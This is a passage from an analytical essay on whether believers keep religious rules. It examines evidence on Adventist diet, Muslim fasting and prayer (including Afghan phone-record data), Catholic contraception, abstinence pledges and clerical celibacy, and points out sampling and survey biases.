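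The Adventist Health Study-2, which began enrolling North American members in 2002, offers a better check on diet. About half of its roughly 96,000 participants follow vegetarian or plant-based diets, according to *Vegetarian Dietary Patterns and Diet-Related Metabolites Are Associated With Kidney Function*. Researchers tested the dietary questionnaire against biological markers and interviews about what people had eaten in the past 24 hours. Smoking was so rare that *Living longer and lifestyle*, an analysis of 7,192 participants aged 80 and over, excluded current smokers.

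Adventists are known for living long, by some estimates up to ten years longer than other people, but this doesn't prove that they follow the diet. Appleby, Crowe and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality in vegetarians and comparable nonvegetarians in the United Kingdom*, followed 60,310 people and found no significant difference in overall mortality between vegetarians and comparable meat eaters. If the same holds for Adventists, their long lives are stronger evidence that they don't smoke than that they don't eat meat.

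Among 29,871 Californian Seventh-day Adventists, men who had joined earlier and belonged longer had lower death rates, according to *A cohort study found that earlier and longer Seventh-day Adventist church membership*. This may be because men who joined earlier had spent more years without cigarettes. But people who grow up in the church also have different parents and childhoods from people who join at 40.

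### Ramadan and the ban on alcohol

Islam requires healthy adults to go without food and drink from dawn to sunset during the month of Ramadan. Surveys suggest that most Muslims do. In Pew Research Center's *The World's Muslims* (2012), a median of 93% of Muslims across 39 countries and territories said they fasted, and a median of 63% said they prayed five times a day. Fasting was much less common in parts of Central Asia and southeastern Europe, and in Kazakhstan fewer than half of Muslims said they fasted.

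People may overstate how much they fast because fasting is admired, and researchers can't watch them all day to check. Some researchers have instead looked for physical signs of observance, such as brighter lights at night during Ramadan. But shops and restaurants may stay open later that month, which would brighten a city whether or not its residents had fasted.

Evidence on whether Muslims obey Islam's ban on alcohol is worse. In countries where drinking is a crime, Muslims who drink have a legal as well as a religious reason to hide it from interviewers. Figures for alcohol sales avoid that problem, but they miss smuggled and homemade drink and include drinkers of other religions. The World Health Organization's estimates range from almost no alcohol per adult in Saudi Arabia to several liters a year in Kazakhstan, where most people are Muslim but there is also a large Russian minority.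 This range suggests that Muslims obey the ban much less in some countries than in others, but it can't separate the effect of religious commitment from the effects of policing or, in Kazakhstan, seventy years of Soviet rule.

### Counting the calls Afghans don't make

*Measuring Religion from Behavior* (Dube, Blumenstock and Callen, 2022) measures prayer without asking people about it. It uses records of 22 billion calls between 2013 and 2020 from one of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone companies. Muslims are supposed to pray five times a day, and talking invalidates a prayer, so people who stop to pray should also stop making calls.

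The economists chose the sunset prayer, Maghrib. For Sunni Muslims, who make up about 90% of Afghans, the time allowed for it starts exactly at sunset and lasts less than an hour. People are usually awake then, and the seasonal shift in sunset helps separate the effect of prayer from that of the end of the working day. Across the country, calls fell by about 24% in the first 17 minutes after sunset and returned to their earlier level after about half an hour. The drop came later in summer and earlier in winter, as expected if prayer caused it.

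To compare places and months, Dube and colleagues calculated a "Maghrib dip":

(calls in the 30 minutes before sunset − calls in the 30 minutes after) ÷ calls in the 30 minutes before

If people near one phone tower made 1,000 calls in the half hour before sunset and 850 in the half hour after, the dip would be 0.15, or 15%.

The dip in calls can show that observance is higher in one place or month than in another, but it doesn't measure what share of Afghans keep the rule. Someone who prays for ten minutes can still make a call in the other twenty, and someone who doesn't pray may hold off because his friends are praying and won't answer. A 15% dip therefore doesn't mean that 15% of those people prayed.

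The researchers tested whether unanswered calls or social pressure could explain the whole drop. Calls to service numbers, many of which reach automated lines, fell by 18%. Internet use fell by 13% and text messages by 10%. Automated lines still answer during prayers, and other people can't easily see someone using the internet, so many Afghans probably stopped to pray.

Dube and colleagues compared the dip with survey answers from about 1,050 people who had agreed to have them linked to their phone records. The survey asked how important six practices were, including daily prayer, fasting in Ramadan and not drinking alcohol. Nearly everyone called all six important, and a survey can reveal little when everyone knows the right answer. Even so, people who scored one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) higher on religiosity had a dip about 44% larger.

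That link is less certain than it sounds. With the usual margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2% to 85%. The clearest result was for reading the Quran daily. The result for praying five times a day, which should predict the dip best, was not statistically significant.

Regional patterns also support the measure. The dip was small in the central provinces, where many Afghans are Shia and have longer to say the sunset prayer. It was somewhat larger in districts that the Taliban controlled, contested or threatened. The Taliban punished people for breaking religious rules, so fear may explain some of the extra observance there, though the Taliban may also have gained ground more easily in devout districts. The dip also grew during Ramadan. Dube and colleagues interpret this as greater observance, but sunset is also when people who have fasted all day eat, and few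 would make phone calls during the meal.

Major drought increased religious observance by about 24% of the modest difference associated with the Taliban's presence. The researchers compared each ten-by-ten-kilometer area with itself over time, accounting for nationwide changes. The effect was strongest on cropland that depended on rain rather than irrigation, so lost income is a likely reason.

Drought led farmers to pray more during the growing season and after the harvest, rather than at harvest. If the reason were that drought left them with less work and more time to pray, the increase should have been clear at harvest, when a farmer's time is normally most valuable. They may have prayed for rain while it could still help, and later for comfort when their income fell.

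Dube, Blumenstock and Callen (2026) also report that observance fell after violent attacks by Islamist insurgents, in the version of *Measuring religion from behavior* that the *Journal of Political Economy* accepted in March 2026. Together with the drought result, this means the same people pray more or less as their circumstances change, even though the rule and their professed religion stay the same.

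### What the 98% of Catholic women did

The Catholic Church forbids every method of contraception except natural family planning, in which couples avoid pregnancy by having sex only on infertile days. Journalists and politicians often say that 98% of American Catholic women use birth control anyway.

In a government survey of women aged 15 to 44, 98% of those who called themselves Catholic and had ever had sex had at some time used a method of contraception other than natural family planning. Jones and Dreweke (2011) reported this figure in *Countering Conventional Wisdom*, written for the Guttmacher Institute, an American research organization that supports access to contraception. The 98% includes a woman who used a condom once at 19 and has followed Church teaching for the twenty years since, as well as a woman who used the pill before she became a Catholic.

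The same report found that 68% of Catholic women at risk of an unintended pregnancy were currently using sterilization, an IUD, the pill or another hormonal method, and only about 2% relied on natural family planning. But the 2% understates compliance, because "at risk" excludes women who are pregnant or trying to be, including Catholics who follow the teaching by welcoming another child.

Even with these corrections, most American Catholic women of childbearing age clearly break the rule at some point, and many are breaking it at any given time. Most don't appear to regard this as a failing. In a 2016 Pew survey, only 13% of Catholics who went to Mass every week called contraception morally wrong. In 2025, more than eight in ten American Catholics told Pew that the Church should allow birth control. These Catholics reject the rule itself, unlike a man who believes drinking is a sin and drinks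 anyway.

### Pornography and the trouble with state averages

Pornography use is a better test of whether believers break rules they accept, since many conservative Christians strongly condemn it. In American surveys, people who often attend services report using less pornography than other people do, but they also have more reason to hide their use.

Subscription and search records, however, seem to show more demand for sexual content in some religious states. In *Red Light States*, Edelman (2009) used data from a large seller of adult website subscriptions and found that Utah, which has a Latter-day Saint majority, had the highest subscription rate of any state after allowing for broadband access. In *Do American States with More Religious or Conservative Populations Search More for Sexual Content on Google?*, MacInnis and Hodson (2015) found that people in more religious states searched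 for such content more.

State-level data can't establish that religious people are secretly the heaviest users of pornography. Suppose two states have 1,000 adults each. In the first, 800 are religious, and 10% of them use pornography, as do 60% of the other 200, for a total of 200 users. In the second, 400 are religious, and 5% of them use it, as do 25% of the other 600, for a total of 170. The more religious state has more users, although religious people in both states are much less likely to use pornography than their neighbors.

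Inferring what individuals do from the average of the place where they live is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy. Edelman's figures are also limited because, even in Utah, the seller had fewer than one subscriber for every hundred households with broadband. Those subscribers could all have been non-members, or all devout.

The surveys could still be wrong. If religious people hide more of their use, the real gap between them and others is smaller than the reported one, and nobody knows by how much. To settle the question, researchers would need to link individual browsing records to each person's religion, as Dube and colleagues linked phone records to survey answers in Afghanistan.

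### Which rules can be compared?

Rules differ in how clear they are, how hard they are to keep, whether other people can see a breach and whether the community punishes one. Most of the figures for the rules above can't show which of these features matters most, but a few comparisons within a single survey are more useful.

Adventists' record on alcohol and meat fits the idea that enforcement matters, but it is weak evidence because the rules also differ in clarity and seriousness. Members vow not to drink, while the church only advises them against eating meats such as chicken.

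Coffee and alcohol among Latter-day Saints are a better comparison, because the same revelation covers both, the church enforces both bans through the same interview, and a cup of coffee is about as visible as a glass of beer. Yet members were more likely to have drunk coffee than alcohol. While 57% called avoiding alcohol essential to being a good Mormon, only 38% said so of avoiding coffee and tea. Among those who had recently drunk coffee, the share was just 17%. Some may drink coffee because they think the ban is minor, while others may have decided it was minor after they started.

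Living among fellow believers seems to matter too. Latter-day Saints outside Utah were more than twice as likely to have drunk alcohol as those in Utah, and Ferguson and colleagues found that the difference remained after they allowed for church attendance. General self-restraint doesn't explain the difference, because Utah members were more likely than other members to drink caffeinated soda or energy drinks (72% against 59%), which the Church permits. But members who want to drink alcohol may be more likely to leave Utah, so living among fellow members may not be what keeps the others from drinking.

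It is harder to judge whether people follow a rule more closely when others can see them. Contraception is private and Catholics often use it, which suggests that people break rules when nobody can see them. But many Latter-day Saints wear temple garments, religious underclothing that strangers rarely see. In the B. H. Roberts Foundation's *2023 Current and Former Latter-day Saint Survey* (2024), 87% said they always or almost always wore them. The sample leaned toward committed members, 85% of whom held temple recommends, and a husband or wife would notice if someone stopped wearing the garments. Even so, privacy alone doesn't seem to make people abandon a rule.

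Believers sometimes follow a harder rule more than an easier one. Going all day without water is harder than stopping for a few minutes to pray, but in Pew's survey of 39 countries, more Muslims said they fast during Ramadan than said they pray five times a day. The fast lasts for one month and whole families keep it together, while the prayers go on all year.

Comparisons between religions are the least reliable, because researchers have asked about very different periods. The survey of Latter-day Saints covered only six months, so someone who drank at 18 and never again counts as keeping the ban on alcohol. The 98% figure for Catholic women covers their whole lives, so it includes a woman who took the pill only at 18.

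## Do teenagers who pledge abstinence keep the pledge?

Many believers grow up with their religion's rules, so researchers rarely know how they behaved before adopting them. An abstinence pledge is easier to study because researchers can interview teenagers before and after they pledge.

The pledges began in the United States in 1993 with True Love Waits, a Southern Baptist campaign that asked young people to promise not to have sex until marriage. Other Protestant and Catholic groups soon wrote their own versions. *Promising the Future* (Bearman and Brückner, 2001) describes stadium rallies, pledge rings and music, and summer camps where every camper had pledged. By 1995, about 2.2 million American adolescents, or 12%, had taken a pledge.

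Federal money for promoting abstinence rose from $73 million in 2001 to $204 million in 2008, according to *Patient Teenagers?* (Rosenbaum, 2009). Officials counted a program as successful if it produced many pledgers, whatever those pledgers did later.

### The Add Health survey

Most of the evidence comes from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health), which began with students in grades 7 to 12 at a representative sample of American schools. Interviewers visited 20,745 of them at home in 1995, returned to most of them in 1996, and reached 15,170 in 2001 and 2002. In that round, most people also gave urine samples to be tested for sexually transmitted infections.

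In 1995 and 1996 the survey asked students whether they had taken "a public or written pledge to remain a virgin until marriage." For questions like this one and those about sex, students listened through earphones and typed their answers into a laptop, so neither their parents nor the interviewer knew what they said. This privacy should make the answers more honest, but all the results except the infection tests still depend on self-report.

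### A delay that varied from school to school

Bearman and Brückner used the interviews from 1995 and 1996 and looked only at teenagers who were still virgins at the first interview. Teenagers who have already had sex have less reason to pledge, so counting them as nonpledgers who failed to wait would have made the pledge look more effective than it was.

Among 5,679 white, Hispanic and Asian teenagers, pledgers started having sex at a rate 34% lower than nonpledgers, after Bearman and Brückner allowed for religiosity, closeness to parents, grades, romantic relationships and other differences. So if 10 in 100 nonpledgers had sex for the first time over some period, between 6 and 7 in 100 similar pledgers would have. The effect was clear only between the ages of about 15½ and 17½. The researchers found no effect among 997 black teenagers, but so many black teenagers had already had sex by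 the first interview that those who hadn't were not typical.

The effect also depended on how many schoolmates of the same sex had pledged. At most schools, students had a fair number of friends and partners from outside the school. At these schools, a pledge made no difference to a teenager who was the only pledger, and each additional percentage point of pledgers lowered pledgers' rate of first sex by about 2%.

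At about 30% of schools, nearly all friendships and romances between boys and girls were with schoolmates. At these schools, pledging instead had less effect as more students pledged. A lone pledger started having sex at about 40% of the usual rate, but the effect disappeared once roughly 30% of students had pledged.

Bearman and Brückner think the pledge works by giving teenagers an identity. In their view, teenagers need some fellow pledgers to sustain that identity, but they also need to differ from most people around them. If everyone at a school pledges, pledging is no longer much of an identity.

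This explanation only partly fits the results, because at the more closed schools the effect was strongest when no other student had pledged. The evidence that pledging stops working when it becomes common is also weak. Only eight of the closed schools had 30% or more pledgers, and the analysis included just 85 pledgers from those schools.

A simpler possibility is that half-hearted teenagers pledge when all their friends do. Bearman and Brückner looked for a characteristic of the schools that might explain the pattern and found none. But they did not know when each student had pledged, so they could not check whether the later pledgers at a school were less serious than the earlier ones.

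### Infections and the 88% figure

*After the promise* (Brückner and Bearman, 2005), by the same two sociologists, uses the later interviews, when the participants were 18 to 24. By then many had reported a pledge in one interview and denied it in a later one, so the sociologists put them in a separate group.

| | Never reported a pledge | Reported a pledge, later denied it | Reported a pledge consistently |
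|---|---|---|---|
| Had sex before marriage | 90% | 79% | 61% |
| Had chlamydia, gonorrhea or trichomoniasis | 6.9% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Had human papillomavirus, or HPV (sexually active women) | 26.5% | 28.5% | 26.7% |

Among consistent pledgers who had ever had sex, 88% had done so before marriage. This figure excludes pledgers who were still virgins, so it is not the share of all pledgers who broke their promise. The 61% in the table includes them, but it only approximates that share, because some unmarried virgins would have sex later and about 14% of consistent pledgers had already had sex when they pledged.

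Consistent pledgers first had sex at a median age of 19, compared with 17 for people who never reported a pledge, and they had fewer partners. Brückner and Bearman therefore expected them to have fewer sexually transmitted infections, but found no statistically significant difference.

That result is weaker than it sounds. Consistent pledgers had a lower rate of the three infections in the table's second row (4.6% against 6.9%), and with so few infections, a real difference of that size could easily miss statistical significance. HPV is much more common, and there was no sign of a benefit for it.

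Johnson and Rector (2005), in *Adolescent Virginity Pledges, Condom Use, and Sexually Transmitted Diseases Among Young Adults*, objected that the study did not measure whether people had ever had an infection. They wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported abstinence education. The objection is fair, and Brückner and Bearman acknowledge that pledgers may have been at lower risk when they were younger. Pledgers may also have kept their infections for longer because they were less likely to be tested. Among sexually active women, 18.5% of consistent pledgers had been tested for the three infections in the past year, compared with 30.3% of those who had never reported a pledge.

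The study also found that 13% of consistent pledgers had had oral sex but not vaginal sex, compared with about 2% of people who never reported a pledge. Pledgers may have used oral sex to stay technically virgins, but the gap could also exist because far more of them had not had vaginal sex and so could fall into this group. *Going Most of the Way* instead compares virgins who pledged with virgins who didn't. After allowing for religiosity, it finds the pledgers no more likely to have other kinds of sex. The Heritage Foundation's *Adolescent Virginity Pledges and Risky Sexual Behaviors* pointed out that a similar claim about anal sex rested on only 21 people.

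### Matching 289 pledgers

Rosenbaum doubted that the adjustments in earlier studies could account for how pledgers differed from other teenagers before they pledged. She started with 3,440 Add Health students who were over 15 in 1995 and had never had sex or taken a pledge. In 1996, 289 of them said they had pledged.

The 289 future pledgers already stood out in 1995. Of them, 64% went to church every week, compared with 36% of the others, and 64% expected to feel guilty if they had sex, compared with 44% of the others.

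Rosenbaum then matched each pledger with nonpledgers who had given similar answers before the pledge. They had to have given the same answer about guilt, and either both or neither had to attend church or a youth group weekly. Among those who qualified, she looked for the three closest to the pledger in their estimated chance of pledging, religious involvement, attitudes to birth control, parents' religiosity and physical maturity. The comparison group had 645 people, some of whom matched more than one pledger.

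She compared the groups on 128 characteristics from 1995 and found no statistically significant differences, though chance alone would usually produce about six. She then compared their lives in 2001, five years after the pledge, when their median age was 22.

| In 2001 | Pledgers | Matched nonpledgers |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever had sex | 73% | 76% |
| Average number of partners, lifetime | 3.2 | 3.5 |
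| Average number of partners, past year | 1.09 | 1.20 |
| Tested positive for chlamydia | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Tested positive for trichomoniasis | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Always used a condom in the past year | 24% | 34% |
| Always used birth control in the past year | 46% | 52% |

The last two rows cover only unmarried people who had had sex. Only the differences in past-year partners, condoms and birth control were statistically significant. Rosenbaum concluded that the pledge probably did not change sexual behavior, though it may have made people less likely to take precautions when they had sex.

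She also argues that the likely errors favored the pledge. Pledgers may be more reluctant to admit to sex, for example, which should have made the pledge look more effective. Other errors would have made it look less effective. Students who had pledged but stopped reporting it before the 1996 interview counted as nonpledgers, and 8.7% of the matched nonpledgers reported a pledge by 2001.

The study was also small enough to miss a modest effect. With the usual margin of error, pledgers could have been almost 10 percentage points less likely than their matches to have had sex, or about 2 points more likely.

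The result for age at first sex has a similar problem. The average was 21.2 for pledgers and 20.7 for nonpledgers. This half-year gap could be due to chance, but the data would also fit a true delay of more than a year. Both averages also look too high, since they would mean that most people in a group with a median age of 22 had started having sex very recently. The ages themselves are therefore hard to trust, though the comparison between the groups may still be useful.

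### Pledgers who say they never pledged

In 2001, 82% of Rosenbaum's 289 pledgers said they had never taken a pledge. Some may have been answering truthfully, because the survey question was now whether they had ever "signed" a pledge, and they may have made only a spoken promise at a rally.

The change in wording can't explain most of the denials, though. Rosenbaum had already compared the 1995 and 1996 interviews, which used the same question, in a study that the Guttmacher Institute summarized in 2006. More than half of the students who reported a pledge in 1995 denied it about a year later. The odds of denying it were about three times as high among those who had first had sex between the interviews, and nearly three times as high among those who had stopped calling themselves born-again Christians.

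Of the teenagers who said in 1995 that they had had sex, one in ten said a year later that they never had. The odds of this reversal were almost four times as high among those who had recently pledged abstinence.

Some of these teenagers may have lied, and others may have forgotten signing a pledge card at a youth group meeting. But the pattern resembles polls about churchgoing, where people seem to report what kind of person they are rather than how often they attend. A teenager who has had sex and left her church may no longer see herself as someone who pledged, while a new pledger may feel that her earlier sexual experience no longer counts.

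Asking adults whether they once pledged and whether they waited can overstate how many people keep the pledge, because those who broke it may be less likely to report having made it. Suppose 100 teenagers pledge and 30 of them wait until marriage. Years later, 15 of those 30 still report the pledge, but only 14 of the other 70 do. A survey would then count 29 pledgers, 15 of whom had waited, which would suggest that about half of pledgers keep their promise when only 30% did.

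The Baptist Courier's *Christians who pledge abstinence outlast non-pledgers, study says* reports on a survey of young married couples in Texas Baptist churches. Six in ten of those who had pledged waited until marriage, compared with three in ten of those who had not. The survey's weakness is that it would have counted pledgers who broke the promise and forgot about it as nonpledgers, and would have missed those who left the church.

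The same caution applies to Brückner and Bearman's figures. If having sex leads people to deny that they pledged, consistent pledgers will look especially faithful, partly because many who broke the pledge are counted in another group.

### Why did another study find a delay?

*Virginity Pledges Among the Willing* (Martino, Elliott and colleagues, 2008), published a few months before Rosenbaum's results, reported that pledges did delay sex. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, surveyed 12- to 17-year-olds by telephone in 2001 and interviewed them again one and three years later. Their main analysis covered 1,105 teenagers who were virgins at the start.

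The researchers gave more weight to nonpledgers who resembled pledgers on 22 characteristics, including religiosity, parental supervision and friends' attitudes to sex. They estimated that 33.6% of pledgers had sex within three years, and that 42.4% of similar teenagers would have done so without a pledge. Before the weighting, the gap was almost three times as large, even after ordinary statistical adjustments, so most of it came from existing differences between pledgers and nonpledgers.

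Age is a weak explanation for the conflict with Rosenbaum's findings. In RAND's *Virginity Pledges Work for Some Teens* (2009), Martino suggests that pledges may work mostly, or only, for younger teenagers, whom Rosenbaum left out. But the pledgers in his own study averaged 15.3 years old, and the study gives a single estimate for all ages. Bearman and Brückner also found their clearest effect at ages 15½ to 17½, which Rosenbaum's study largely covered.

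The length of the studies is a better explanation for their different results. Martino and colleagues stopped following participants when they were 15 to 20, while most of Rosenbaum's were in their early twenties. The political scientist Tobin Grant made the same point in Christianity Today (2009). If a pledge makes people wait an extra year, it will produce a large gap between pledgers and non-pledgers at 17, when many of their friends are starting to have sex. By 22, most people in both groups will have had sex, and the gap will have nearly closed. The pledgers would still have started later, and Rosenbaum's data on age at first sex were too imprecise to rule out such a delay.

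Differences in method may also explain some of the gap. Rosenbaum compared teenagers on far more characteristics, and she measured them before anyone had pledged. Martino and colleagues asked about the pledge and everything else in the same first interview, when some teenagers had already pledged months or years earlier. Their analysis excluded pledgers who had already had sex and counted those who no longer admitted to the pledge as nonpledgers. The remaining pledgers had already kept the promise for a while, which would make pledging look more effective than it is for someone who has just pledged.

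Comparing pledgers with nonpledgers who are equally religious and wary of sex could instead understate the pledge's effect, because pledging may have made some teenagers more religious or more wary.

The two studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Martino and colleagues found a reduction of about 9 percentage points, which is just within Rosenbaum's margin of error. Martino's estimate is imprecise too, and the true reduction could be only a point or two. A short delay during the teenage years, with little or no difference by the early twenties, would fit both sets of results.

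### Breaking the pledge and being changed by it

A pledge can change some people's behavior even if most people eventually break it. Taking the RAND estimates at face value, and assuming that no one had sex sooner because of a pledge, 100 pledgers would divide roughly like this after three years:

- 58 had not had sex and would have waited that long anyway.
- 9 had not had sex but would have without the pledge.
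- 34 had sex despite the pledge.

(The numbers add up to 101 because of rounding.) So about two-thirds of the pledgers were keeping their promise after three years, but the pledge made a difference to fewer than one in ten.

More pledgers break the pledge as they get older. Five years later, 53% of pledgers in Rosenbaum's study were unmarried and had already had sex, and others had probably had sex before marrying. Most pledgers therefore broke their promise to wait until marriage, though the pledge may have led some of them to start having sex a little later than they would have otherwise.

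Some pledgers keep part of the promise. *Religion, pledging, and the premarital sexual behavior of married young adults* (Uecker, 2008) found that premarital sex was common even among pledgers in a sample of 2,079 married young adults from Add Health. But pledgers who had sex before marriage were more likely than others to have had it only with the person they later married. A yes-or-no question about premarital sex would not distinguish them from pledgers who ignored the pledge entirely.

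### When pledgers do have sex

A pledge could do harm if it left teenagers who broke it unprepared for sex. Bearman and Brückner found that pledgers' odds of using contraception the first time they had sex were about a third lower than other teenagers'. They think it is hard to promise to stay a virgin until marriage and still carry a condom. They found no sign that pledgers who had sex lost more self-esteem than other teenagers did.

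The evidence on pledgers' later condom use is mixed. Rosenbaum found that pledgers used condoms less than non-pledgers over the past year, but found no significant difference the last time they had sex. Brückner and Bearman found that pledgers were less likely to have used a condom at first sex, but not at their most recent sex. Martino and colleagues found that pledging had no effect on how consistently teenagers used condoms. Pledgers seem less prepared when they first have sex, but some may catch up once they are having sex regularly.

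*Broken Promises* (Paik, Sanchagrin and Heimer, 2016) looked at pregnancy and HPV rather than condom use, which people often misreport. It compared young women in Add Health who had broken a pledge with sexually active women who had never taken one. Earlier studies had found similar rates of HPV and unmarried pregnancy in both groups. But pledgers usually start having sex later and have fewer partners, so their rates should have been lower if they took equal care. After accounting for differences in exposure to risk, the study found that women who had broken a pledge were more likely to get HPV and to become pregnant outside marriage.

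Sanchagrin and colleagues suggest that people can drop a belief faster than the habits that went with it. A woman may stop believing that she must wait until marriage to have sex but still not be used to planning for sex. The infections and pregnancies fit that explanation, but the pledge may not have caused them. Women who pledged may have had worse sex education or stronger objections to birth control before they pledged, as Rosenbaum's pledgers did.

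### The pledge and the commitment behind it

Rosenbaum's pledgers and their matches behaved very differently from American teenagers in general. Fewer of them had had premarital sex or several partners, and more were married. The columnist William McGurn thought most news reports had missed this. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Religious Teens Differ Little in Sexual Behavior*, he attributed the difference to the teenagers' conservative and religious surroundings rather than to the pledge.

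He is right that the study compared religious teenagers mostly with each other. It tested whether a pledge has any further effect on teenagers who already go to church and expect to feel guilty about sex. A small effect of pledging is compatible with a large effect of religious upbringing, but it doesn't prove one, since religious families may differ from others in many other ways that affect when their children start having sex.

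Signing a pledge also doesn't guarantee much commitment. Salon (2014) describes a survey in which 65% of pledge signers had had sex. Signers with stronger religious commitment were more likely to have kept the pledge, while those who mainly took part in religious activities reported more sexual behavior. But some signers may have become less religious after they had sex, so we can't tell from the survey whether weak commitment came first.

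Pressure to pledge might further weaken the link between pledging and delaying sex. Martino and colleagues limited their estimate to teenagers inclined to pledge, and they doubt that a pledge would have much effect on someone pushed into it. If they are right, a program that signs up a whole class could collect many more pledges without delaying sex for many more teenagers.

All of this evidence is getting old. The teenagers in Add Health and the RAND study were born in the 1970s and 1980s, and the youngest are now in their late thirties. Sanchagrin and colleagues cite a government survey from 2006 to 2010 in which 12% of women and 7% of men under 25 said they had pledged. The true shares were probably higher, given how many people deny an earlier pledge. But that survey measures only how common pledging still was, and a pledge might have a different effect on teenagers who grew up when people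 had smartphones and married later.

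## Do priests, monks and nuns keep their vows?

If a formal promise can govern anyone's private life, it should govern a Catholic priest's. He promises lifelong celibacy as an adult, after years of training, whereas a teenager can sign an abstinence pledge in a minute at a rally. The Church employs the priest and usually houses him, and his parishioners expect him to live without sex.

### What they promise

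Canon law, the legal code of the Catholic Church, requires priests to observe "perfect and perpetual continence", meaning complete sexual abstinence, and celibacy, meaning that they remain unmarried. As de Weger (2022) explains in *Unchaste Celibates*, abstinence is the main duty and celibacy exists to protect it. A priest who has a secret affair breaks his promise even if he never marries.

The Catholic Church made celibacy compulsory for its clergy in 1139, but its Eastern branches ordain married men, and it has accepted some married clergy from other churches.

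Diocesan priests, who mostly serve in parishes, promise celibacy and obedience to their local bishop, but they can own a car and have savings. Monks, nuns and other members of religious orders vow poverty, chastity and obedience. Poverty usually means the community owns the property and the individual owns little or nothing. Obedience means a superior can decide where members live and what work they do.

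Buddhist monastic rules vary by country. In Japan, most Buddhist priests marry. In the Theravada tradition, the main form of Buddhism in Thailand, Sri Lanka and Myanmar, a monk follows 227 rules. If he has sexual intercourse, he ceases to be a monk and can't be ordained again. Lesser rules forbid him to accept money or eat solid food after noon. Many Thai men become monks for only a few weeks or months. A monk may give up his robes at any time, so one who leaves to marry has broken no rule.

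### Why nobody has a reliable figure

People who claim to know how many priests are celibate are usually guessing, because a priest who is having an affair has good reason to hide it, and so may his partner and his bishop. *Celibacy in Crisis* (Sipe, 2004) quotes a spokeswoman for the American bishops who said on television in 2000 that she believed 99.44% of priests kept their celibacy, a figure that comes from an old advertisement for Ivory soap. The same book quotes a priest who compared celibacy to a unicorn because he had read beautiful descriptions of it but never found one.

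The answer also depends on what counts as a breach. The Church regards masturbation as a sin, but many priests told Sipe that they didn't consistently confess it. Counting masturbation as a breach would give a much higher failure rate than counting only sex with another person.

The period a figure covers matters even more. As with weekly churchgoing, a figure for one moment doesn't show whether the same people are always involved. If 10 in 100 priests are in a sexual relationship at any given moment, they could always be the same 10, or every priest could have one four-year relationship in a 40-year career.

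Lung cancer deaths helped show whether Latter-day Saints smoked, and the nearest equivalent for celibacy is the number of children born to people who vowed it. Stephen de Weger, who studies sexual misconduct by clergy, said in a webinar that, by a conservative estimate, priests have fathered at least 10,000 living or known children worldwide (reported in Wiering 2025, *Australian sociologist*). This number doesn't show what share of priests broke their vows, because most sex doesn't lead to a birth and one priest can have several children.

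### Sipe's estimate

The best-known estimate comes from Richard Sipe, an American psychotherapist and former Benedictine monk and priest. He concluded that only about half of priests were abstinent at any one time. In a breakdown of his estimate by QUT, the Australian university where de Weger works, 20% of priests were sexually involved with women, 15% with men, and 8% were engaged in what Sipe called experimentation. The rest of those who weren't abstinent had occasional, opportunistic sex.

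Other writers sometimes report the estimate as a claim about belief. De Weger, for example, writes that, according to Sipe, half of clergy have stopped believing that chastity is necessary. This is a different claim, because a priest can believe in chastity and fail to keep it, or reject it and still abstain from sex.

Sipe based his work on about 1,500 people. According to *‘Hippie ex-priest’ put ‘Spotlight’ on sexual abuse*, a profile of Sipe, about 500 were priests whose case files he had from treating troubled clergy, and another 500 were priests he interviewed. The remaining 500 were lay people who had been priests' sexual partners or victims.

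A sample like this can describe the kinds of things priests do, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many priests do them. Everyone in the last group was there because a priest had broken his promise. The case files will also overrepresent sexually active priests if those priests are more likely to seek therapy. Suppose that 20 of every 100 priests are sexually active, and that half of those 20 seek therapy, compared with a tenth of the other 80. The therapist will see 10 sexually active priests and 8 abstinent ones, so more than half of his patients will be breaking their promise, although only a fifth of all priests are.

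Sipe knew that his patients were unusual and did not simply count them. But he never drew a random sample, so nobody can check whether he corrected for this enough. A critic in Books and Culture notes that Sipe admitted that neither he nor anyone else had done a random or systematic study of priests' sexual behavior.

Andrew Greeley, a priest and sociologist who had spent much of his career on surveys, was harsher. In a Beliefnet column, he called a former priest's data "garbage" because it came from clinical interviews, people the former priest had heard about and people he had met at meetings. Greeley didn't name him, but the journalist Jason Berry, who knew both Greeley and Sipe, describes Greeley making the same objection to Sipe's 1990 book. Berry also makes clear in *For Richard Sipe, pattern of deceit in celibate culture was his Wittenberg* that the quarrel was personal. Sipe had used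 Greeley's novels to illustrate how priests use women, and Greeley complained that Sipe had questioned his celibacy.

Greeley is right to object to the sample, but his own evidence doesn't show whether priests keep their vows either. He cited a 1994 survey in which only 14% of priests called celibacy an overwhelming problem, though priests who have given up on celibacy may not consider it a problem.

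*Question of celibacy revisited* (Soulsman, 2005) reported that the psychologist Thomas Plante, a consultant on the training of priests, respected Sipe's research but thought far fewer than 50% of priests were sexually active. His opinion is informed but no easier to check than Sipe's.

### Priests accused of abusing minors

Much better records exist on the sexual abuse of children and teenagers. Such abuse is a crime against someone who cannot consent, which is far more serious than breaking a promise of celibacy. The figures matter here mainly because people have used them to estimate how many priests have sex with adults.

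In 2004, John Jay College of Criminal Justice in New York published a study commissioned by the American bishops. Its researchers asked dioceses and religious communities to report every allegation of abuse in their records. A total of 4,392 priests and deacons were accused of abusing someone under 18 between 1950 and 2002, about 4% of those in active ministry during that period. All but seven of the 195 dioceses that took part reported at least one accused priest.

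The share was almost 10% for diocesan priests ordained in 1970 and under 4% for those ordained in 1990. Priests ordained later had less time to offend, and victims often wait decades to report abuse, so part of that drop may be temporary. Among priests in religious orders, the share was 2.7%, roughly half that of diocesan priests. Members of orders take more vows, but many also have less contact with parish children, and some communities may have kept poorer records.

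Later inquiries in other countries found roughly similar rates. In Germany, personnel files from 1946 to 2014 contained accusations against 4.4% of clergy. Australia's Royal Commission put the figure at 7% of priests who served between 1950 and 2010. The inquiries used different records and methods, so they don't show that Australian priests were worse than German ones.

A few of the accused priests were probably innocent, but a larger number of guilty priests were almost certainly never accused, because many victims never tell the Church. A Dutch inquiry counted 774 victims. But when other researchers surveyed a random sample of the Dutch population, 2.7% of men and 0.7% of women reported childhood sexual abuse within the Catholic Church, which would mean far more victims.

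These studies give Sipe some support. He estimated in the 1980s that 6% of priests became sexually involved with minors. In a 2009 court statement, *Affidavit of A.W. Richard Sipe*, he pointed out that the John Jay study found accusations against 6.5% of priests ordained in the years his research covered. Even Greeley, using Chicago's records, put the figure at 5% in 1993.

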